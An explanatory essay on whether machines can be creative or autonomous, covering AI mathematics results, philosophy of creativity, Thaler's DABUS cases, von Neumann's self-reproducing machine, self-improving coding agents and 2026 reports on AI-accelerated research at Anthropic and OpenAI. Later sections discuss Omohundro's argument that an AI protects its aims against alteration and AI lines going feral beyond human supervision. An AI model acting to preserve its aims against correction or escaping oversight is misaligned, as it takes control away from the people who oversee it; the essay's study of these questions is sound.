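Two out of 68 is a low score, but everyone who had tried the problems before had failed to solve them, and Bloom had picked hard ones. By late October 2026, Epoch AI had recorded solutions to 17 of the 68, counting those that people found with or without AI. It also noted that the training data of the models it had tested ended in June at the latest, before any of the solutions appeared. This rules out the usual worry about a benchmark, that the models learned the answers in training.

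In all these cases people chose the questions. That can be a large part of the work, because a mathematician needs good judgement to see that a problem is worth attacking and might now be solvable. In comments that Willison (2026) reproduced in September, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort" to solve it first. He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions. If Tao is right, people may lose the credit for identifying promising problems just when that has become one of their main contributions.

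Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring the possibilities within an accepted way of thinking, and transforming that way of thinking so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. The models' tendency to connect papers is a clear case of combining. Their mathematical results look mostly like exploration, sometimes of areas that experts had searched for decades. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly distinguishes finding a new move in chess from inventing chess. None of the AI results discussed here is like inventing chess, but very few human results are either. The best of the AI results plainly meet Boden's tests for a creative product.

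### Does creating require an agent?

People's opinion of a work depends partly on who they think made it. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* describes an earlier experiment in which people rated paintings as more beautiful, novel and meaningful when they were told that a human had painted them. This could be simple prejudice, or it could reflect a reasonable view that "creative" describes how something came about as well as what it is like.

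The philosopher Berys Gaut argues that creating requires an agent who acts with a purpose, and with some understanding and judgement of what she is doing. *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) reports two of his examples. Movements of the earth's crust produce diamonds, which are valuable and sometimes unlike any earlier diamond, yet nobody calls the crust creative. And if someone accidentally knocks over some paint and it makes a beautiful picture on a canvas, she hasn't been creative either, even though she is an agent.

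Elliot Paul and Dustin Stokes also think that creativity requires agency. According to Xie (2025), in *Human Creativity and AI*, Stokes's reason is that to call something creative is to praise it, and we don't praise people for accidents. Paul and Stokes apply this requirement to machines in "Computer Creativity Is a Matter of Agency". On their view, no poem or proof can show that a computer is creative, because the same words could have come from something that wasn't an agent.

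One reply is that this changes the subject from creativity to autonomy. Whether machines can create now depends on whether they have purposes, and perhaps on whether those purposes are their own. Someone who doubts that machines have purposes will deny that they create, however good their work becomes, and the evidence from research ideas and mathematics will be irrelevant to her. Paul and Stokes could accept this and say that creativity and autonomy are connected. But creativity would at most require the machine to act for some purpose, which could come from someone else, as a commissioned painter's does.

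Gaut's examples also support a weaker requirement than agency, which is that the process must depend on whether its results are any good. The earth's crust and the spilling paint, like the Collatz program, would have behaved in the same way if the results had been worthless. A model that tries a line of proof, detects that a step fails and starts again from a different idea is different, because its result depends on whether the argument works. One could call this process creative without deciding whether the model has purposes in the full sense. But natural selection might then count as creative too, since what it keeps depends on what works. Gaut would probably take that as a reason to insist on an agent, while Daniel Dennett would have been happy to accept it.

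Even this weaker requirement is hard to meet, because it is hard to tell good work from bad. In the 2024 experiment on research ideas, Si and colleagues tested whether language models could tell the best ideas from the worst. The best model agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, although the reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more often. That model's judgement therefore did little to improve its ideas. In mathematics, models can judge their own work much better, and Lean can correct them when they are wrong. So the same kind of system can be closer to being creative in one field than in another.

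Philosophers also disagree about how much a creator has to intend. Maria Kronfeldner argues that creating has to be partly spontaneous, because someone who can foresee the finished work at the start is only carrying out a plan. This fits with Gaut's view, since a novelist can intend to write a novel without intending its last line. Her requirement also doesn't obviously exclude machines, since OpenAI's model presumably didn't have the disproof in any form before it worked it out.

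Boden was more cautious than either side. In *The Creative Mind* she argued that computers could *appear* creative, but she didn't think science alone could settle whether they could *really* be creative. In her view, calling a computer really creative would be partly a moral decision to respect it as we respect people and to take its interests seriously. She was right that more than science is involved. But before making such a decision we would want to know some facts, especially whether the computer has any interests, and we can't learn that from a list of its best proofs.

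### Machines as authors and inventors in court

Courts have had to deal with machines that supposedly create mainly because of Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist. In 2018 he applied to register copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named a system he had built, the Creativity Machine, as its author and said that it had made the picture without human help. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that an author has to be human. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the refusal stands.

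The appeals court based its answer on the wording of the Copyright Act. The Act gives ownership to the author at the start, and a machine can't own property. It also measures the length of copyright by the author's life, provides for widows, widowers and children, and mentions the author's nationality and signature. These are good reasons to think that Congress had human beings in mind, but they don't concern how the picture was made. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The court didn't consider this, because he had told the Copyright Office otherwise.

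Thaler also lost his patent cases in most countries. He named another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light. In 2022 an American appeals court held that the word "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2023. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him in December 2023, also holding that an inventor must be a person. It assumed that his account of how DABUS had worked was correct, without investigating it. In Australia a judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court overturned the decision in 2022.

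The judges who refused Thaler mostly assumed that his claims about DABUS were true, though they could have rejected those claims if they had thought that DABUS could originate nothing. A defender of the objection from programming therefore can't cite these rulings as evidence. Her opponent can't cite the patent that South Africa granted Thaler in 2021, which named DABUS as the inventor, because the country's patent office checks that the forms are in order and doesn't examine the invention. A law allowing machine authors wouldn't make any machine more original.

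In 2024, Germany's highest civil court also held that only a human can be an inventor, but it let Thaler's application go ahead once he had named himself as the inventor, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention.

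## What changes when machines design their own successors?

When a court refuses to name a machine as an inventor, it can usually name a person instead, because somebody built the machine or told it what to do. If one machine designs another, that person is a step further removed, and after fifty steps she may know nothing about the last machine. The objection from programming implies that this distance makes no difference. If everything a machine produces comes from its programmer, and it produces a second machine, then whatever the second machine does also comes from that programmer. But human beings also come from a long line of ancestors, which as far as we know had no programmer.

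### From Butler to Good

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, raised the subject in 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, he described machines as a kind of mechanical life advancing much faster than animals and plants, and wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

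People built all the machines, which looks like a weakness in the comparison with evolution. In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional scholar answers that red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee either, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. This is a good answer about reproduction but not about design. Bees may have influenced clover by preferring some flowers to others, but they didn't plan new kinds of clover the way engineers plan new machines.

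According to *Self-Reproducing Machines*, several writers had discussed machines that would reproduce and improve by natural selection within ten years of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) identifies their most prominent theme as the fear that machines would replace human beings as the dominant intelligent species. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave us the word "robot", the robots need written instructions to make more of themselves. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes the play's climax as a struggle over who will own those instructions. Some later science fiction writers imagined machines that redesign themselves, with each improvement speeding up the next. *The Next Evolution* treats their stories as forerunners of current ideas about superintelligence.

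The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, suggested that programming alone might not produce an intelligent machine, and that people might have to build partly random networks and then train them (Good, 1962). His 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

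Good's machines improve because each understands how to design the next, but a line of machines can also improve by mutation and selection without any of them understanding anything.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. The task seems to involve an infinite regress, because the machine needs a plan of itself. If it carries the plan inside it, the plan has to include a plan of the plan, and so on.

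Von Neumann's solution has four parts:

- A builder, *A*, reads a tape that describes a machine and builds that machine out of loose components. It can build any machine that a tape can describe.
- A copier, *B*, makes a second copy of a tape without interpreting it.
- A controller, *C*, runs the builder, then the copier, and puts the new tape into the new machine.
- The tape carries the description. If *X* is a machine, call its description *D*(*X*).

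To make the machine reproduce, von Neumann gave it a description of its own working parts, *D*(*A* + *B* + *C*). The builder reads the tape and makes a new builder, copier and controller. The copier duplicates the tape. The controller puts the duplicate inside the new machine, which is now ready to do the same:

In von Neumann's scheme for self-reproduction, *A* builds a machine from a description, *B* copies the description, and *C* controls both and gives the copy to the new machine. When the combined machine *A* + *B* + *C* is given its own description, *D*(*A* + *B* + *C*), it produces a second *A* + *B* + *C* with a copy of the same description.

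The regress disappears because the tape describes everything except itself. It doesn't need to describe itself because the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language she can't read. Living cells turned out to use the same method, reading their DNA to make proteins and copying it for the next generation.

This double use of the tape explains why some changes are inherited and others are not. Suppose the tape specifies an arm with ten segments. If the machine's own arm loses a segment but still works, its offspring will have ten, because the builder works from the tape. But suppose the copier makes a mistake and writes "eleven" on the new tape. The builder has already read the old tape, so the offspring has an arm with ten segments and a tape that specifies eleven. Its own offspring, and all later descendants, will have eleven segments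 and a tape that specifies eleven, until another mistake occurs. *From Idea to Reality* reports that von Neumann was interested only in machines with "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations", and not in crystals, which reproduce in a trivial way as they grow.

Von Neumann's machine can build machines more complicated than itself because its builder will follow any description. This may be surprising, since a car factory is far more complicated than a car. Let *F* be a device the parent lacks, such as a drill. If the parent's tape reads *D*(*A* + *B* + *C* + *F*), the offspring will have everything the parent has plus *F*. How complex the offspring can be depends on the tape, and mistakes can lengthen a tape. If the copier accidentally repeats a stretch, later mistakes can alter the duplicate while the original keeps working.

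An objector is right that the design for the drill must already have been on the tape. But nobody put it there if it arose through copying mistakes and remained because machines with drills left more offspring.

Von Neumann wanted machines that could evolve to solve difficult scientific and engineering problems, but he never saw one do so. Before he died in 1957, he had designed only one version in detail, laid out on a grid of squares. The machine and its tape would have filled about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the time, and nobody ran even a simplified version until 1995. The design also did not account for energy or repairs.

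Nils Aall Barricelli got numbers to evolve in 1953, on the computer that von Neumann's group had built at Princeton. He used a row of squares, each either empty or holding a whole number. Under his earliest rules, which he had tried by hand on graph paper, a number such as 3 copied itself three squares away. If two numbers landed on the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. The numbers reproduced, varied and adapted to their surroundings, but Barricelli complained that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with help from another number nearby. Groups of numbers began to reproduce together, and some became parasites on others.

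By 1960 Barricelli was making rival groups of numbers play a simple game for the right to a square, with part of each group serving as its strategy. In some runs the groups got better at the game, though not consistently, and in one a parasite stopped its hosts from improving further. Barricelli had chosen the game and how to turn numbers into moves, but he had not written the strategies. His first attempt also shows that for a line of machines to become more complex through reproduction and mutation, the rules must allow small changes to add up to new abilities.

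### Smart's reply to Ziff

J. J. C. Smart, an Australian philosopher who identified mental states with brain states, answered Paul Ziff in 1959 by appealing to machines that make other machines. Such machines are a problem for both of Ziff's arguments. If a robot's maker is itself the latest in a long line of machines, there may be no man whose whim could explain the robot's groans. Machines that reproduce, inherit traits and evolve are also harder to dismiss as not alive. Levy's *Artificial Life* (1992) reports that the physicist James Doyne Farmer expected organisms originally designed by people to evolve into something else within fifty to a hundred years, and to be "alive" under any reasonable definition.

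In *Philosophy and Scientific Realism* (1963), Smart argued that human beings are physical mechanisms. Some opponents relied on Gödel's theorem that no formal proof procedure can cover all of number theory. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Smart replied that where people go beyond formal proof, they use the informal and often inconclusive methods of science, and that a computer could in principle be programmed to use those methods too. He also agreed with Thomas Hobbes that freedom is compatible with determinism.

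Anyone who agrees with Smart about freedom doesn't need evolution to answer Arthur Samuel's claim that a mechanism can't have a will. Evolution becomes important for people who can accept that their choices have causes, but not that another person arranged the causes. The argument for them runs:

1. Natural selection, which nobody programmed, gave human beings their natures.
2. Human beings are autonomous all the same.
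3. Mutation and selection could alter a line of machines as thoroughly as they altered our ancestors.
4. So machines late in the line could be autonomous too, unless they differ from us in some other way that matters.

This is a general form of the argument, and Smart shouldn't be held to every step of it. It concludes only that such machines are possible, and it removes one reason for thinking they aren't. Evolution also produced ferns and tapeworms, so having evolved is not enough for autonomy. An evolved machine would still need to weigh reasons and act on aims of its own, and the argument doesn't establish how likely evolution is to produce that.

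Someone who believes that God designed human beings will reject the first premise. But if she also thinks that people govern themselves, she already accepts that a designed being can be autonomous. Someone who thinks that nobody is autonomous will reject the second premise, but in her view machines are no less autonomous than people. Most of the disagreement is about whether the machines would differ from us in some other important way. The obvious candidate is that a human programmed the first machine in the line.

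### Robots that build ROBOTS

Hilary Putnam used a line of machines for another purpose, to examine how makers think about what they have made. He imagined a community of robots with the same psychology as human beings. At first they know nothing about their own construction, and they might have a creation story with robot gods on a robot Olympus. Over the centuries they develop science and begin to build robots themselves. Putnam called these later machines ROBOTS, in capitals, because the robots regard them as mere robots.

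He wrote that sooner or later a robot philosopher will argue that robots have sensations and ROBOTS do not. The philosopher will say that when robots say a ROBOT "thinks that something is red", they mean only that it is in a certain physical state, one that helps it tell red things from other things. When they say the same of a fellow robot, the philosopher will add, they don't mean that he must be in any special physical state.

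People say the same about robots, and the robot philosopher's reasons are no better than theirs. He already knows how the ROBOTS work, physically and psychologically. Putnam thought the philosopher had no further fact to find out and could only decide whether to accept ROBOTS as members of his linguistic community. Putnam believed we would be in the same position with robots. He favoured accepting them, because he thought discriminating against a mind for having a hard body was as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

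Putnam's story is effective against anyone who argues "I built it and I know how it works, so there is nobody in there", because the robot philosopher can make the same argument about a ROBOT that we make about him. It is less effective against a sceptic who thinks the robot philosopher is right about ROBOTS and wrong about himself. The claim that we have only a decision to make is also doubtful, because if a robot can be in pain, deciding that it can't will not change that. Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper at the same meeting, thought Putnam was "too ready to give robots the vote".

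The story is about consciousness, but it also bears on autonomy. A ROBOT is further from any human programmer than a robot is, yet it has the same relation to its maker as the robot has to us. So extra generations don't make a machine more independent unless something changes along the way.

### How much of the first program is left?

The text of the program is one thing that might change. Suppose each generation rewrites 5% of the design, picking the lines at random, and keeps the other 95%. After *n* generations, the share of the original text that nobody has touched is

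0.95ⁿ.

Half of the first programmer's code is gone after 14 generations. A program that began with a million lines of that code would still contain about 77,000 of them after 50 generations and about 6,000 after 100.

Real lines of descent don't change so evenly. A machine that copies itself badly leaves few descendants, so selection tends to protect whatever does the copying. Histone H4, one of the proteins that cells wind their DNA around, differs between peas and cows at only 2 of its 102 positions, after more than a billion years of separate evolution. If 2% of the machine's text is protected like this and the rest changes as before, the share of the original text left after n generations is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.95ⁿ. That is 9.5% after 50 generations, and it never falls below 2%.

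But counting lines is a poor way to measure how much of the first programmer's influence is left. She could translate a checkers program into another programming language, replacing every line, and it would play the same moves for the same purpose. When a company trains a new language model from scratch, the model may share no weights with the previous one, even though the company trained both to do the same things. A small change to the code can also have a large effect. In 2019 OpenAI described how a bug had reversed the sign of the reward while it was training an early language model on people's preferences. The model learned to write the kind of text that people had been told to rate lowest.

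So we need to track the aim separately from the text. If *q* is the chance that a generation changes the aim, the chance that the aim is unchanged after *n* generations is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table compares the 5% rate of rewriting with a one-in-a-thousand chance per generation that the aim changes.

| Generations | Original text left | Chance that the aim is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 99% |
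| 50 | 8% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 82% |

After 200 generations, a program that began with a million lines would have about 35 of them left, but it would probably still have its first programmer's aim. If *q* were 5% instead, the aim would be as likely to be lost as any given line. We can't work out *q* for real machines from the model, because it depends on how the changes come about and whether anybody, human or machine, checks the aim before approving a new design.

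### Does authorship pass down the chain?

An objector may say that a programmer can be the author of a program even if none of her original code survives in it. The first programmer wrote a program that wrote another, and so on for fifty steps, so on this view she is indirectly the author of the last one.

Causes pass down a chain in roughly this way, but authorship passes only through links that add nothing. A photocopy of a photocopy of a poem is still the poet's work. If von Neumann's machine copied its tape perfectly for a thousand generations, the thousandth machine would still be his design. A link that adds something gets the credit for what it added, as a pupil does for her own essay.

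The objector can still point out that the line of machines began with a designer, while the line that led to us did not. In 1973 Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested that a civilization elsewhere in the galaxy might have deliberately sent the first microbes to Earth. If we found that this was true, and that the senders had also designed the microbes, we still wouldn't conclude that the senders wrote *Middlemarch* or made your decision to move house. So a designer at the start of a line isn't enough to rule out creativity or autonomy later in the line.

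We might think differently if the senders had foreseen *Middlemarch* and chosen the microbes to produce it. So the objection has some force when the first designer could predict the later machines and chose the first one to produce them. Such prediction is very hard over a long line of mutations, because small changes early on can have large effects later.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reject the view that a machine belongs to its maker because it would not exist without him. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, they argue that one being deserves less moral consideration than another only if there is a relevant difference between them, and that having been made by someone is not such a difference. Their conclusion is about how we should treat machines, but the same reasoning applies to whether machines govern themselves. Children owe their existence to their parents,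 and we don't attribute the children's choices to the parents for that reason.

### Is a random change any better than a programmed one?

If mutation gives a machine its aims, those aims come from luck, and it is hard to see why luck would make them the machine's own. Someone who let a roulette wheel make all her decisions would govern herself no more than someone who took orders.

This is correct, but the argument from evolution relies on chance only to explain how a design could arise without anybody choosing it, not to show that the machine is autonomous. Selection then keeps some changes and discards others, which is not a matter of luck in the same way. The lucky events also took place before the machine existed. Similarly, chance settled which of 2²³, or about 8.4 million, possible combinations of chromosomes you got from each parent, but that doesn't mean you make your choices at random.

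Most evolutionary algorithms don't involve real chance. They get their mutations from a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. With the same seed and the same scores, the whole run comes out the same. A programmer could replace the formula with readings from a piece of radioactive material, which would make the run impossible to predict even in principle, but the resulting machines would be no more self-governing than before. Whether they governed themselves would depend on abilities such as noticing that two of their aims conflict and working out which to give up.

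### Breeding to human standards

The comparison with natural selection is weakest when people do the selecting. Dogs have evolved under human control for thousands of years, and breeders chose many of them for obedience. If people keep the machines that please them and discard the rest, many generations of selection might only make the machines better at serving people.

Even the word "breeding" may overstate how much engineers leave to evolution. In *Reply to Alan Winfield on Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2015) denied that robot intelligence was mostly evolved. She wrote that people carefully design most of a robot's body and information processing, sometimes leaving a small remainder to an evolutionary algorithm, and concluded, "That's not evolution." Training now determines much more than it did in the robots she described, but people still choose what to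 train for.

In *Against Willing Servitude*, the philosopher Adam Bales discusses the Deltas, a caste of servants in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. The state breeds them and, when they are babies, gives them electric shocks for looking at flowers so that they won't waste time on nature as adults. Bales suggests that this is wrong partly because being created and moulded as servants seems to impair the Deltas' autonomy. He has the same concern about AI systems, whose desires people will probably shape as they would shape a tool. A long line of descent doesn't remove the concern. The Deltas have the same four billion years of evolution behind them as everyone else, but a few years of conditioning still cast doubt on whether their wants are their own.

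One reply is that a selected animal still has wants that differ from its breeder's. A shepherd wants the sheep in the pen so that he can shear them, but his collie wants to herd. If there are no sheep, it may try to herd children or chase cars, which its breeders didn't intend. Selection to human standards can therefore produce aims that the selectors don't share, which counts against the claim that a bred machine could have only its breeders' aims. This reply doesn't address Bales's concern about whether a being can govern itself if others shaped its wants to suit them.

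A line of machines might also begin under human selection and later escape it. Dingoes descend from dogs that people brought to Australia more than three thousand years ago, and most have lived without breeders since. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had argued that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems. In "The Selfish Machine?" (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that evolution is less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it with foresight. They compare current AI development to domestication and say that developers can select for docility even in a ruthless market. But they accept that AI systems could become dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision, which is also the change that would most weaken the comparison with dogs.

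Evolution can also make things less independent. In "Could Humans and AI Become a New Evolutionary Individual?" (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg consider whether people and AI systems could come to depend on each other so closely that selection would act on the combination. Something like this happened when a cell took in a free-living bacterium. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy and can no longer survive alone. A line of machines might likewise evolve for a very long time and end up as part of something else.

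People could also select for independence. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend giving human-grade AI the freedom to explore values other than those its designers might impose. They are especially worried that designers will be tempted to build such an AI to want to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. People who followed their advice would still decide which traits to select for, but they would select machines that were free to reject some of what they had been given.

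### Designers that protect their aims

Good's machines plan their successors instead of relying on mutations. Planning might keep a line of machines much closer to its first program than blind variation would.

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system that has an aim and can foresee the results of its actions will usually try to keep that aim, because a version of itself with a different aim would stop pursuing the original one. He gave the example of a machine that loves books and could be altered to enjoy burning them. By its present standards the alteration would be a disaster, since its future self would destroy the books it now wants to collect. The same reasoning applies when the machine designs a successor. It may rewrite every line of the program to make the successor better at collecting books, but it has a strong reason to make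 sure the successor still wants to collect them.

In the model above, a designer with foresight tries to make *q* as small as possible while rewriting as much of the text as it likes. Under natural selection, an aim can drift whenever the change does no harm to reproduction. If Omohundro is right, the argument from evolution doesn't carry over directly to machines that design their successors deliberately, because the fiftieth machine may have exactly the aim that a human gave the first.

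One reply is that wanting to preserve an aim doesn't guarantee success. Omohundro's book-lover has a clear aim and knows what it is, but a trained network has no line of code that states its aims, and it may have no single aim. Such a machine would have to identify its aims before it could pass them on. It would then have to train the successor and check the result, a problem human developers haven't solved for their own models. A small error in each generation would be enough to change the aims greatly over many generations.

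Keeping an aim can also be a sign of self-government. A woman who refuses a pill that would make her stop caring about her children is protecting something that is hers, even though it came from evolution and her upbringing. A machine that examined its aim, understood the alternatives and decided to pass the aim on to its successors would be doing something similar. But a machine might also protect its aim automatically, without being able to question it, and then its successors would only be inheriting the first programmer's instructions. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know whether the machine could have given up its aim if it had found good reasons to.

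Deliberate redesign is therefore better evidence for creativity than for autonomy. If a machine works out a new design and can explain why it should succeed, the machine deserves much of the credit for the design, as it would not for a lucky mutation. But the same foresight also lets the machine keep the purpose that a human chose for its first ancestor.

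## How far do AI systems now design their successors?

AI systems write much of the software around them and help with the research that leads to the next model, but by the end of November 2026 none was known to have designed and trained a complete successor on its own. The clearest case of a machine rewriting itself is an academic experiment from 2025, which kept a record of every change. Far more of this work happens inside companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but outsiders can check little of what they report.

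### A coding agent that edits itself

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined a program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. In practice, nobody can prove this about most changes to a real system. Adding a tool, for example, might help a program or make it perform worse. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a test of whether the changed version does better.

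Their machine is a growing collection of coding agents. A coding agent is a language model combined with ordinary software that lets it read, write and run code. The first agent was deliberately simple. It used Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
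2. Have the parent read the records of its own test runs and propose a feature to add.
3. Have it write that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of being picked as a parent is roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of children it already has. So an agent that solves 30% of the tasks and has one child is about three times as likely to be picked as one that solves 40% and has four children.

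On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was tested on, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, so part of its apparent gain was specific to those tasks. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing a file by line and for replacing short passages. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best one.

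Zhang and colleagues also tried having the original agent make all the changes. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This result matters most for the question of successors because it suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents, as well as at solving the test problems. The archive also helped. A search that always built on the latest version did worse, and two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

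The improvements also carried over to a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

But the agents never altered the language models they worked with, whose weights stayed fixed throughout a run. People also chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for keeping agents and picking parents, which the agents could not change. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the models for later work. Even without retraining, a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

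### The descendants of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Later systems have opened more of this process to change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores a parent agent by the performance of all its descendants as well as its own, since a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewing agent comments on the coding agent's work and the two evolve together. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

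The Mendel Gödel Machine probably has the highest reported scores of these systems. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that earlier agents learned from one failed attempt at a time. Their agents can also study attempts at several tasks together, or compare their own attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the family. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives scores of 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot for what appears to be the same system.

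Those scores are much higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but they don't show how much better the method is. The newer system used a different language model, Qwen3.6, and a better model raises the score whether or not the agent improves itself. Chance can also shift a score on 60 tasks by about ten percentage points in either direction. And SWE-bench is so widely used that its problems are probably in models' training data, as Zhang and colleagues noted in 2025.

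### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI use AI to work on the language model itself, which these experiments left fixed. In an early, small example, AlphaEvolve helped train the models it runs on. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and added, "We are not there yet."

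The company reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. By its count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its systems in May 2026. But human engineers still had to review code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review had become the bottleneck. The article mentions Amdahl's law, which explains why a huge gain in one activity can make little difference to the whole. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then

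overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and becomes eight times faster. Their work as a whole becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625) ≈ 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, their work would only be twice as fast.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads". The reported figure was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget). "Leads" here still means working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The rise is too large to dismiss, but the percentage depends on where one draws the line between leading work and assisting with it. It also measures a share of the work rather than of the progress, and a quarter of the tasks could account for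 much less than a quarter of the improvement in the next model.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures running time, so it includes the hours agents spend on approaches that fail.

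In OpenAI's other data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, rather than an automated intern, by March 2028.

All these figures come from companies reporting on themselves. Most measure activity, such as code and running time, and OpenAI acknowledges that the link between such measures and research progress is uncertain.

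### An outside assessment

The best independent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other uncertainties into account, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3.

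METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Its best guess, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounted for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace would have been about 1.18 without that contribution. AI therefore multiplied the pace by about 1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6. This is less than a doubling, though it excludes any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

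The public can't check the 80% figure. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to verify but argued, in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason for the redactions, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

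Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's warning that the benchmark index may exaggerate how much the models have improved, because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison.

Still, benchmark scores are better evidence than employees' estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of all the work, the models should have been improving far more than twice as fast. In a separate survey by METR (2026), people who use AI tools reported working a median of three times as fast, but said the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier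 Anthropic report, it also gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because people find such gains hard to judge.

Anthropic's position changed over the autumn. It has promised extra precautions once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, its public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that in the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the speed-up was more than double, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic revised its stock-market listing documents to say that the threshold should be treated as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma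 privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

Anthropic can treat the threshold as reached even if no model has built its successor, because its policy also calls for the precautions when the company only expects a doubling. METR found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

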